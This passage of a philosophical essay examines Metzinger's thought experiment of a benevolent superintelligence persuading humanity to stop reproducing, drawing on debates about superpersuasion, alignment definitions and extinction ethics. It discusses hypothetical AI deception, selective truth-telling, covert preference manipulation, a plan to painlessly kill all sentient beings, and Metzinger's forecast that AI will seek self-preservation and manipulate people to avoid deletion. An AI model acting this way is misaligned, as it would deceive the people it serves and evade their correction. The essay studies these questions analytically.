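Metzinger writes that the AI "reveals" a hidden ranking among people's values, so his BAAN argument depends on that ranking already existing. If Gloor is right, a verdict for or against births would partly reflect what the AI's makers put in. Gloor, who wrote for a research institute that works on reducing suffering, thinks there are many reasons to give suffering priority and that existence bias is a concept "with substantial merit". But he objects that an AI that looks only at happiness and suffering misses people's life goals and what gives their lives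 meaning. Some of the students at Mainz had made the same complaint. One said that writing a doctoral thesis added more value to life than momentary pleasures did, and Metzinger classed such remarks as attempts to explain away the low scores.

Gloor then asks what people should do if they could have a superintelligence work out their values exactly as they intended. They could allow it to reach an antinatalist conclusion, or veto that conclusion in advance. A veto would mean treating the preference for continued existence as an axiom that is not open to question.

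One argument for leaving the question open is that earlier generations had serious moral blind spots. If a slave-owning society had told its AI never to question slavery, it would have made that mistake permanent. But if there are no moral facts, a long chain of reasoning may not lead to conclusions that the AI's makers would recognise as progress. Gloor thinks the challenge is to give the AI the right amount of guidance.

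People could also let the AI argue for an end to births but give it no power to bring one about. An error would then be easier to correct, since people who wrongly kept having children could still stop later, whereas nobody would be left to reverse a wrong decision to stop. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering would answer that every year of delay brings millions of new people who will suffer.

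Gloor prefers a compromise in which different value systems each get most of what they want. He thinks a good plan for the future should have the broadest possible support, involve comparatively little suffering, and include safeguards so that small mistakes don't lead to catastrophe. The need for broad support "most probably rules out universal anti-natalism", but he considers Scenario 2 compatible with such a plan. He would also tolerate some suffering in it. For example, if people's idea of a good life includes rock climbing, he thinks it would be uncooperative to object to their occasional fear of falling.

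### From a judgement to an attempt at persuasion

An AI that judged births to be wrong would still have to decide what to do about it, and Metzinger writes only that it "decides to act benevolently". His earlier essay describes two possible responses. If the AI's sole aim is to minimise suffering, the obvious plan is to kill all sentient beings painlessly and without warning. Metzinger calls the possibility that an AI would silently prepare to do this for purely ethical reasons "the problem of the anti-natalist robot". A more moderate AI would respect the right to life of those who already exist and try only to prevent new lives. He adds that someone who wants to minimise suffering in a population depends on its consent and cooperation. This gives the moderate AI a reason to use persuasion, though a superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

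The BAAN essay raises persuasion only towards the end, when Metzinger asks what would happen if the AI tried "to convince us" that it was time to end biological life on Earth peacefully. He has already said that most humans could never accept such a conclusion, however good the arguments. He thinks the war he predicts would probably follow in Scenario 2 as well.

A German version of the essay, *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* (Metzinger, 2017), adds that the AI would know about this risk in advance. An AI that expected a war might keep its conclusion to itself, or spend decades preparing people for that conclusion without telling them why. But hiding its purpose would be hard to reconcile with the full respect for people's interests that premise 2 assumes it has.

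The German version also offers BAAN as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no trace of other civilisations if the universe probably contains many advanced ones. The idea is presumably that those civilisations built benevolent superintelligences and then died out. This would explain the lack of traces only if nearly all of them had died out this way and their machines had also stopped emitting detectable signals. Metzinger says a fully rational superintelligence would have no problem with ending its own existence if it saw good reasons to.

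Metzinger has since become less confident that AI would be so detached. In an interview published as *Das ist sozusagen ein Bug in der Evolution* (Stieler 2025), he said it seemed almost certain to him that AI systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves, because a system that no longer exists can't go on learning. To such a system, humans would be both a resource and a risk, and it would have to manipulate them to keep its resources available and avoid being deleted. It would therefore have a motive to influence people on a large scale, but as long as it relied on humans to keep it running, it would also have a reason to want more of them.

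Existence bias seems to give less support to Metzinger's prediction of war than he suggests. He defines the bias as a drive to prolong one's own existence, and the AI isn't asking anyone to die. In the 2025 interview, he distinguishes two goals that evolution has built into people: staying alive and having children. Monks and nuns give up the second without giving up the first, as do many people who don't want a family. A person could therefore want to stay alive as strongly as Metzinger describes and still agree to have no children. His theory gives a strong reason to expect people to fight an AI that tried to kill them, but a weaker one if it only argued with them.

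## The view that persuasion has limits no intelligence can remove

An AI trying to end births by persuasion would have to convince people who mostly don't want that. Whether a superintelligence could do this depends on whether superpersuasion is possible, meaning the ability to persuade far better than the most persuasive humans. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks extra intelligence soon stops making a persuader more effective. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. The host, Rob Wiblin, agreed, though he worries about AI far more than Caplan does.

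In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan made the claim more exact. He treated the time an AI would need to convince him, T, as a function of its intelligence, I. A cleverer AI needs less time, but T never falls below some minimum:

T(I) → T_min as I → ∞

He is sure that T_min for killing himself is more than ten seconds. He suspects it may be infinite, in which case no AI could ever convince him to do it.

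Hardly anyone would dispute the claim about ten seconds. But an AI that opposed births would have much longer, since most people can have children for 25 years or more. It would also be asking for something that many people already choose. If T_min for giving up children were five years for a typical person, Caplan could be right about ten words and the AI's plan could still work. Only his "maybe ever" would rule the plan out, and he supports that with little more than his own confidence.

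Another of Caplan's ideas supports the sceptics more strongly, although he uses it to explain elections. He argues that self-interest predicts people's political views very weakly. One vote almost never changes the result, so a rich man loses practically nothing by voting for a tax that would make him poorer. Celebrities who vow to move to Canada if the other side wins tend to stay at home, because moving is expensive. By the same reasoning, an AI might persuade most people that births should end, and they might still go on having children.

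### What a clever speaker may lack

Sceptics argue that intelligence can't always make up for a lack of means. A chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that communicates by text would have to learn enough about a person to model their brain, and then convey enough to steer it. Two people who sound alike could differ internally, just as two computers can show the same pixels while one runs Linux and the other Windows. An attack that works on one of those computers will usually fail on the other. Brains may also be chaotic, like the weather, so that small errors in the model soon ruin its predictions.

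Ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^47 different messages, or about 156 bits of information. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so an AI couldn't come close to specifying what each of them should do in ten words. If it talked with someone for an hour a day for 15 years, at 9,000 words an hour, it could use about 49 million words, nearly five million times as many.

Even that might be too few to control a brain in detail, but changing a decision requires less. A fire alarm carries one bit of information and can empty a building, because the people inside already want to live. The limits of text are therefore a strong reason to doubt that an AI could move someone's arm by playing a noise, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could influence a hesitant couple by giving them another reason to wait.

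People also persuade one another through rewards and social consequences. A son who sends his mother no flowers on Mother's Day will find her sad when they next meet, but if a chatbot asks him for flowers, he can close his laptop. A car salesman can offer a ride in a fast car, and an employer can offer money and a better position. An AI starts with no money, body or social standing. If most human persuasion depends on such incentives, eloquence alone may not make an AI very persuasive.

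This argument weakens as AI systems gain resources. An AI that ran a company well could pay people or promote them, and someone who consults an AI about everything has already given it more standing than a stranger has. But an AI that relied on payments or blackmail would not show that words alone could end births. Part of the dispute is about what counts as persuasion. One sceptic rejected the idea of superpersuasion for a year and a half, until a friend explained that believers also include bribery, blackmail and drugs in the term.

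Famous persuaders may owe more to their circumstances than to their skill. Most politicians who rose from nowhere did so once or twice, in one country, and there are no good examples of anyone doing it in several political systems. Rasputin had great influence over Russia's imperial couple because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son. Others at court didn't believe this, and some of them murdered him. Steve Jobs's "reality distortion field" sold computers and phones but had little effect on anything else. According to one sceptic, even ordinary sales depend mostly on finding the right customers and making a lot of attempts. An AI could make more attempts than any salesman, but it couldn't rely on choosing its audience if it had to convince nearly everyone.

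Believers answer that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity. An AI could also wait, since its plan would take a century anyway, or it could support many human allies and drop those who got nowhere.

People also resist when they notice that someone is trying to change their minds. In 2025, a writer for a prediction market, where users bet play money on future events, tested this informally. He opened a bet on whether users could persuade him to settle that same bet as YES, and promised to try very hard to settle it as NO. At the start, he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that he would refuse. For a month, users sent him cat pictures, threatened him with bad ratings and offered money to charity. He called persuasion "thermostatic" because he noticed that the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. But he settled the bet as YES, after pledges of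 about $4,000 to charity and a month of messages from one persistent user.

A reader objected that peer pressure works the other way, because each person who urges a friend to drink makes it easier for the next to join in. With births, some people might have larger families in defiance of the AI, while a couple whose friends were all childless might find it easier to remain so. If rival developers had equally capable AIs, people who wanted children could use one to answer the arguments against having them.

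### Are people too hard to fool?

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people resist persuasion because they are quite good at working out whom to trust. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, he claims that mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers or religious leaders almost never changes public opinion much, and that people are too hard to influence rather than too easy. His evidence includes the failures of Nazi propaganda and American presidential campaigns, according to the abstract of a University of New England talk, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*.

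Mercier's explanation is evolutionary. Listening has to benefit the listener on average, or people would have evolved to stop doing it, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. So people check what others tell them. According to an interview in leapsmag's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, they consider whether the speaker shares their interests, is competent and has a reputation for honesty, and, with more complex claims, whether the argument makes sense. Mercier and several colleagues called this epistemic vigilance in a 2010 paper.

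Vigilance should matter most when a mistake would have serious consequences. Someone can believe that the Earth is flat and go to work as usual, but a woman who wrongly decides against having children may lose something she badly wanted. Mercier, quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, writes that people reject messages that conflict with their views or "preexisting plans" unless they have the right cues. Having a family is one of the firmest plans many people ever make.

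According to the same passage, long-established trust, proven expertise and sound arguments can overcome this resistance. A superintelligence that had cured diseases and given a couple 20 years of good advice would have the trust and the expertise. If its arguments were also sound, as they are in Metzinger's scenario, vigilance would offer no protection, because the purpose of vigilance is to filter out bad information. Vigilance would be more of an obstacle to Russell's climate system, because the system would be arguing for something its listeners had good reason to reject, and they would have a chance to notice.

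Mercier's reviewer thinks he underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception work. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people may have excellent reasons to trust an AI, unlike the salesman they tend to picture, and little incentive to look for the one piece of advice that is wrong. Vigilance might also fail because some of the usual cues mean less when they come from a machine. A long, thoughtful letter shows that a person took trouble over it, but an AI can easily write a thousand of them. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) offers the hypothesis that making chatbots useful may give them characteristics that bypass vigilance, even if they are accurate and nobody intends to deceive.

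### The case for superpersuasion

Believers in superhuman persuasion ask why the ability to persuade should stop at the best human level. Socrates might have thought nothing could be colder than a winter night in Athens, but physicists later used experiment and theory to show that the limit, absolute zero, is far lower. Nobody has established such a limit for persuasion. Believers also cite extreme human examples. Hitler joined a party that had 55 members by one account, and 14 years later he ruled Germany. Muhammad first converted his family and friends, and within two decades of his death his followers controlled the Middle East. Much of the later expansion in both cases came through armies, but each man first had to persuade people to fight for him.

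An AI could combine skills that rarely occur in one person. It could read a listener's mood as well as a good therapist while remembering every study on the subject, and it would never lose its temper or run out of time to think. It could also simulate the listener, try thousands of arguments on the simulation and use the one that worked best.

How much this helps depends on how the effects of arguments are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 100 arguments will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Testing 100 times as many arguments improves the result by only about half. The simulation will also be wrong about some arguments. If its errors are as large as the real differences between arguments, the one it picks out of 10,000 will average only 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, slightly better than the best of 100 from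 a perfect simulation. Believers could reply that a few arguments may be far more powerful than a bell curve allows. Sceptics think there are no such arguments, and this calculation can't settle the disagreement because it assumes a bell curve.

An AI could also tailor its arguments to each person, while a politician has to give much the same speech to everyone. It could talk to one woman about her career and to another about the climate, and return to the subject for years. In practice, the benefit may be small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that the persuasive power of near-future AI is likely to come less from personalisation than from training and prompting models to use more information. One sceptic guesses that dividing people into about 100 types would capture most of the advantage. But political experiments last minutes, and knowing someone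 well may matter more over 20 years.

Some users of today's chatbots have already acted against their own interests. UBC's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), an interview with the computer scientist Vered Shwartz, mentions ongoing lawsuits over chatbots' potential to harm users. Believers also point to people who wrecked their lives because a chatbot had convinced them that they were geniuses or historically important. If weak systems can do this by accident, a superintelligence could presumably do more on purpose. Sceptics reply that such cases are fairly rare and mostly involve people already prone to psychosis. The cases also don't show that a chatbot can steer people, because making someone lose touch with reality is much easier than leading them to a particular decision and getting them to stick to it.

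### How persuasive would the AI have to be?

A scale proposed on an online forum ranks persuaders by their power over other people. The right-hand column of this table adds a guess at how each level would affect births.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Possible effect on births |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuades less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman | Almost none |
| 2. Ordinary human | Matches a friend who really wants something, or the best salesman at a local dealership | Some couples wait longer or have one child fewer |
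| 3. Charismatic leader | Gives some people goals they would never otherwise have had | A committed minority gives up having children |
| 4a. Mass charisma | Does the same to huge numbers of people, with different arguments for each | Most people might stop |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Many of the remaining people might stop |
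| 5. Complete control | Makes anyone do anything their body is capable of | Births end whenever the AI chooses |

The person who proposed the scale would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible, and Caplan's ten words belong at or near level 5.

Ending births would probably require at least level 4a, and an AI might need level 4b to convince people who believe that God commands them to have children. The scale measures only how strongly a persuader affects the people it reaches, but extinction depends just as much on how many people it reaches and for how long.

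### Many small effects

An AI wouldn't need to control anyone in order to change a society. Take a couple with an 80 per cent chance of having a child, or odds of 4 to 1, and assume that an AI's advice lowers the odds by a tenth each year. After the first year, their chance is still about 78 per cent, a change that a small experiment would probably miss. After 15 years, the odds are

4 × 0.9^15 ≈ 0.82

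and their chance has fallen to 45 per cent, although no single conversation had much influence.

This assumes that the effects last. If half of the accumulated effect wore off each year, the odds would never fall below 3.24, and the couple's chance would stay above 76 per cent however long the AI kept talking. So whether small effects accumulate matters at least as much as how large each one is.

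Small effects can also spread between people. A woman who decides against children changes what her younger sister sees as normal, and an AI that convinced a few popular film-makers could reach millions of people who never spoke to it. Caplan himself thinks it "almost certain" that the printing press caused Europe's wars of religion, though no printer controlled his readers. But an influence that halved births would still be far from ending them, and each further reduction would have to come from people who had so far resisted.

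### A permanent ceiling or a delay

Some sceptical arguments, such as Caplan's minimum time and the limits of text, would hold for any intelligence, while others concern only the next few years. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* likewise notes that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how persuadable people are, which could restrict further gains in persuasiveness.

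Other sceptics accept that superpersuasion may be possible but argue that it will come late. Persuasion helped human ancestors survive and reproduce much more than mathematics did, so evolution has probably made people better at it. Training an AI to persuade is also slow. A computer can check a proof at once, but a developer might have to wait ten years to learn whether a conversation had changed someone's family plans. Developers could let AI systems practise on one another, though what works on an AI may not work on a person. But a company with millions of users could train its AI on whether they bought what it recommended, which would provide feedback within minutes.

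Recent evidence has somewhat weakened the case of sceptics about timing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do in written conversations. Caplan has also misjudged AI before. He bet against its performance on his university exams, and said his jaw dropped when GPT-4 got an A.

Caplan's bet with the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky won't settle whether an AI could persuade everyone to stop having children. Caplan wins if there are still humans on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. He would win even if an AI had already done so, because billions of people would still be alive on that date.

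A better test would use firm, demanding plans that have nothing to do with children, such as emigrating or training as a doctor. If an AI could repeatedly talk people out of such plans in several different cultures, and those people hadn't resumed their plans years later, it would be hard to maintain that persuasion stops improving near the human level or works only when circumstances are favorable. People who expect a superintelligence to overcome these limits would have reason to worry if, after several generations of much more capable models, the newest persuaded people no better than the oldest, even when each had months of conversation and detailed knowledge of the listener.

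Neither result would force either side to abandon its view. A believer could always say that the next model will be clever enough, and a sceptic could say, as many people do about hypnosis, that those who changed their minds must have wanted to.

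## Whether success would show the AI to be misaligned

If an AI persuaded nearly everyone to stop having children, many people would take that as proof that it was misaligned. Metzinger would disagree, at least about the AI in his thought experiment, which acts out of concern for people. They could agree about everything the AI did and still disagree about whether it was aligned, because researchers use "aligned" in several ways.

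### Four standards of alignment

The AI researcher Paul Christiano prefers a narrow definition of alignment, which he calls intent alignment. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". An intent-aligned AI can still be badly mistaken, like an assistant who tries to do what her employer wants but books him into a hotel that closed last week. It can also be aligned with someone whose wishes are terrible, such as an extinctionist. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that people's intentions may be faulty even when they express them clearly.

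Another standard is whether the AI satisfies people's present preferences. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) associates this standard with Russell, among others. Developers usually infer these preferences from people's choices, such as which of two answers they like better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that such preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A preference is adaptive when a person has fitted it to limited options, as when a woman stops wanting a second child because she can't afford one.

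Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguishes what people choose from what they would choose if they knew more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

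The broadest standard for alignment is based only on results. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, describes the field as research on how to build advanced AI so that running it produces "good outcomes in the real world". This defines a research topic, but it is easy to turn into a test by which an AI is aligned if things go well when people run it. LessWrong's *AI alignment*, which uses nearly the same definition, adds that "good" stands in for complicated ideas that are still under debate.

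### Five ways to succeed

Imagine that a developer builds an AI to help people think honestly about how to live, and never asks it to end births. It persuades nearly everyone to stop having children anyway. It could do so in at least five ways:

1. It argues honestly, giving its full reasoning and the best objections. People would still agree with it if they knew everything it knows.
2. It tells only selected truths. Couples hear about pain, regret and money worries, but never about parents who are glad they had children.
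3. It deceives people by faking evidence that a new virus will leave the next generation severely ill.
4. It becomes such a good companion over 20 years that people gradually lose interest in having a family. It never argues for anything.
5. It argues honestly but is mistaken. Its reasoning contains a flaw that neither the AI nor anyone else notices, and there was nothing wrong with having children.

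The second and third cases assume that people would have kept having children if they had known all the facts. The table shows whether the AI meets each standard. The preference standard has two columns because the answer changes after the AI has persuaded people.

| Case | Developer's intention | Preferences before | Preferences after | Extrapolated volition | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
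| Honest argument | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Selective truth | No | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Deception | No | No | On the surface | No | Disputed |
| Companionship | Depends on its aim | No | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

If alignment means trying to do what the developer intends, an AI that honestly persuades people to stop having children is aligned whether or not it is right, because it is trying to give the help the developer asked for. It would be misaligned, even if it were right, if the developer had told it to stay out of family decisions. An AI that faked evidence would be misaligned because the developer wanted honesty.

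Selective truth is a less obvious failure, since every explanation leaves something out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that it is often possible to persuade people without explicit lies by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. Whether this is a failure of intent alignment depends on why the AI leaves things out. A doctor who skips the rarest side effects to save time is still trying to inform her patient, whereas the AI in the table is trying to win the argument.

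Under Christiano's definition, the companion is misaligned if it set out to reduce births, but aligned if it was only trying to be good company, as its developer wished, even though births fall just as far. Some researchers therefore find the definition too narrow. They think a well-meaning AI that corrupts people's values is a central part of the alignment problem, but a definition based on motives counts this as incompetence.

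Under the preference standard, an honest argument, a manipulative one and a blunder look almost the same, because in each case people wanted children before the AI influenced them and don't afterwards. Only deception is partly different. A couple who believe in the virus no longer plan to have a child, but they still wish they could have a healthy one, so the AI has satisfied the preference they now state while frustrating that wish.

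Extrapolated volition distinguishes the honest AI from the mistaken one, because a person who knew everything would notice the flaw in the mistaken AI's argument. The companionship case is harder to judge because nobody in it lacks a fact. The answer depends on whether people would have approved, on reflection, of becoming people who don't care about having a family. Some would probably be horrified and others relieved. Yudkowsky calls this "spread", meaning that the extrapolation gives no predictable answer, and wants the AI to leave people's options open in such cases.

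The "yes" for honest argument may also be too generous. In the same essay, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should need far more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to keep it out of one. A strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60 per cent. A future without births is very narrow, so a minority who still strongly wanted children after full reflection could perhaps block it. But Yudkowsky writes later in the essay that these rules might not belong in the AI's initial design.

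Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests extrapolating the wishes of only those people who are alive, partly because they are a simple group to agree on. People not yet born would therefore have no say. A reader objected that someone with many children could just as well argue for counting future generations. Another reader discussed the philosopher Sobel's worry that an idealised version of a person might find ordinary life so inferior to its own that it would recommend death. Such an idealised self might well recommend against births too. This reader proposed giving it only the knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time and resources.

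Four entries in the last column are "disputed" because the verdict depends on whether the end of humanity would be bad. Lying to people adds a harm but doesn't settle that question. The honest-mistake case fails only because it assumes the AI was wrong about births.

### Satisfying preferences by changing them

An AI that can change people's preferences can satisfy those preferences by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), co-authored by Russell, examines this problem formally.

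Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the AI chooses an action, and the action moves the world into a new state and earns a reward. The rule that assigns rewards stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A task then consists of

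M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of states of the world, Θ the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, and R_θ is the reward as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it. One action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it.

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out hating the idea, and rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, and each moment counts as Bob sees it at the time, exposing him at every one of H steps is worth

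−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

This equals 0 for two steps and 100 for three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob against his original wishes. The original Bob thinks the AI should never show him such material, while the converted Bob thinks it always should, so no plan is best by both standards. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous.

They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a change that the person can't reverse. If people are on average more satisfied after the change than they could ever be without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction as people feel it at the time will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. This is because the loss from changing someone happens once, but the gain continues. For example, a couple might have a satisfaction of 5 a year with the wish for children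 and 7 without it, and losing the wish might cause distress worth 30. The extra satisfaction would take 15 years to make up for the distress, so an AI that plans 10 years ahead would leave the couple alone, but one that plans 20 years ahead would talk them out of wanting a family.

Making an AI plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and does its damage later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it even when an AI that looks further ahead might not.

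Carroll and colleagues then compare eight definitions of what an aligned AI should maximise. The right-hand column, added here, shows how each definition applies to an AI that could end people's desire to have children.

| Definition | Whose judgement counts | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Ending the wish, if people are then happier for long enough |
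| Final reward | The person at the end | Ending the wish, if the converted approve in retrospect |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Births, even for people who later change their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Whatever people would have come to want anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Serving people without affecting the wish |
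| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | No long campaign, but any influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, for example their extrapolated volition | Whatever that version recommends |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only what none of them finds worse than doing nothing |

All eight have flaws. Some reward influence that people would object to, and others are so restrictive that an AI may be unable to do anything useful. Judging by people's initial preferences can keep them stuck with wishes they have good reason to drop, or even push them towards a life they will hate. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. An AI that serves his initial wishes encourages him to write and keeps him writing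 for as long as it can. Such an AI might also encourage a couple who long for a child to have one, even if they would be miserable as parents.

Final reward is especially relevant because it resembles how developers train today's chatbots. People rate each answer after reading it, so the model gains if the answer itself sways their rating, for instance through flattery. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) notes that current methods still treat human preferences as fixed.

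ParetoUD is the proposal of Carroll and colleagues themselves. A plan π qualifies only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the plan's expected value as a person in state θ judges it, and π_noop is the plan of doing nothing. Among the plans that qualify, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This would stop an AI from ending the wish for children, because the people who have that wish would object. It doesn't matter how delighted they would be afterwards. But the rule gets stricter as the AI gets more persuasive. A superintelligence that could turn people into almost anything would need the approval of almost every possible version of them, including some that only it could create. It might have to do nothing at all.

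The mathematics also can't show which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in Bob's example, while keeping all the numbers, can make the same influence look desirable. For example, a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves the rest could have exactly Bob's scores.

Their examples are simple and assume that the AI already knows what people want and how that will change. This doesn't weaken their main conclusion much, since a real AI would have the same difficulty and also be uncertain. A more serious gap, which they acknowledge, is that people can't directly express preferences about how their preferences change. A woman may want children, not want to lose that wish, and still want to hear any good argument against having them. She would accept losing that wish through honest argument but not through the influence of a charming companion,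 though the result is the same.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests one possible explanation for her reaction. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about them but shouldn't be the target of alignment. On this view, an AI that changes what people want without giving them a reason is like someone who warms a thermometer in his hand and claims to have heated the room. If an honest argument is good, it gives people a new reason, and their changed preference reflects it. But the fact that an argument convinced people may not show that it is good.

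### When being convinced is evidence

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that having children is wrong, and an AI's argument then convinces her that it is. How strongly her conviction supports that conclusion depends on how often the AI convinces people when it argues for something false.

Assume first that it convinces people 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 10 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Out of 1,000 equally unlikely claims, 10 would be true and 990 false. She would end up convinced of 9 true claims and 99 false ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a claim is true, given that it has convinced her, is

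(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 per cent. The conversation has made the claim eight times as likely, but it is still probably false.

Now let the AI convince people 99 per cent of the time when it is right and 98 per cent of the time when it is wrong. The result is

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.010

so she is almost exactly where she began. What counts is the ratio between the two success rates, which has dropped from 9 to about 1. A persuader who can talk anyone into anything provides no evidence by succeeding. If inaccurate claims persuade people about as well as accurate ones, as some experiments with current models have found, the ratio may already be low.

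This advice is hard to follow, because a woman who has just been convinced won't feel 8 per cent sure. It is more useful to an onlooker, or to someone deciding beforehand how much to trust such a conversation. An onlooker can learn less from the number of converts than it might seem, because their judgements may not be independent. If two people judged the argument independently, each with the 90 and 10 per cent rates, and both were convinced, the chance that it was right would rise to 45 per cent. But if both missed the same flaw, the second person's agreement would add hardly any evidence, and the agreement of eight billion people who had all talked to the same AI could be no better evidence than one person's.

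She could learn more by checking the argument than by noticing that it convinced her. If an AI proves a theorem, a simple program can check each step, however eloquent the AI is, but moral philosophy has no such program. The AI's record might also help. If it had been right on thousands of questions that people could check, she would have a reason to start well above 1 per cent. But she would then be relying on its record rather than on the argument, and a good record in medicine or physics may not carry over to ethics.

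An AI could therefore be friendly and honest and still lead humanity into a permanent moral mistake. Its developers might even cause this by trying to make it wiser. For example, they might train it on professional philosophers' ratings of its arguments, which would reward arguments that sound right to philosophers even if they are wrong. One suggested remedy is to penalise the AI whenever its judges approve of a provably wrong argument, in the hope that it becomes worse at persuading people of falsehoods in general. The person who suggested this doubts that it would work. It also requires provably wrong arguments, which are scarce in ethics.

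*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI which is extremely persuasive but not reliably truthful would undermine beliefs that people form through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting. Someone who sees a wall that looks red and then learns that the lighting is red loses her reason to think the wall is red, although it may be. Learning that an AI can make any case sound compelling would similarly remove a person's reason to accept its case against having children, without showing that the case is wrong. The same would be true of its arguments for having children.

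If the AI is right, her distrust is a disadvantage, because with a ratio close to 1 she would dismiss a sound argument just as she would a bad one. To avoid that, people would need an AI that is much better at arguing for true conclusions than for false ones, and some way to confirm that it is.

### Would a freely chosen extinction be bad?

How we judge the outcomes depends on whether success would show the AI to be misaligned. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) considers nearly the same case, in which a superintelligence convinces everyone that Benatar's asymmetry is true and humanity slowly dies out. Torres calls this unlikely but not impossible.

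Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. Views on whether extinction is bad for any other reason fall into three families.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, so they imply that nothing is wrong if people freely stop having children. The philosopher Jan Narveson accordingly denied that anyone has a duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar result through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that people now alive couldn't reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction if allowing it had no involuntary bad effects on them.

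The two versions could differ on deception. If a couple never found out that the virus was a fake and lived contentedly without children, little would be wrong with the result on a view that counts only suffering and early death. The deception could still be wrong on Finneron-Burns's version, because the couple had an interest in deciding for themselves and did not give it up voluntarily.

On further-loss views, it is also bad that there would be no more people. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a constant population of 5 billion and lives of 100 years, there could be 500 trillion more people. If their lives would be good, and if good lives that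 never happen count as a loss, losing them outweighs almost anything that could happen to the people alive today.

Other further-loss theorists care less about the number of people. Some would regret that nobody was left to finish science or enjoy music. Others think humans may be the only beings in the universe that can act for moral reasons. All of them would call the outcome very bad, however freely people had chosen it. Some could make an exception if the AI had enough moral worth. Nick Bostrom, for example, has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". A superintelligence might fit that definition, in which case humanity would continue after the last human died.

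Pro-extinctionists believe that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. Torres thinks most pro-extinctionists would welcome an AI that brought about extinction by voluntary means. Simon Knutsson would be more reserved, because he thinks an empty world would be the best possible one but wouldn't call it good.

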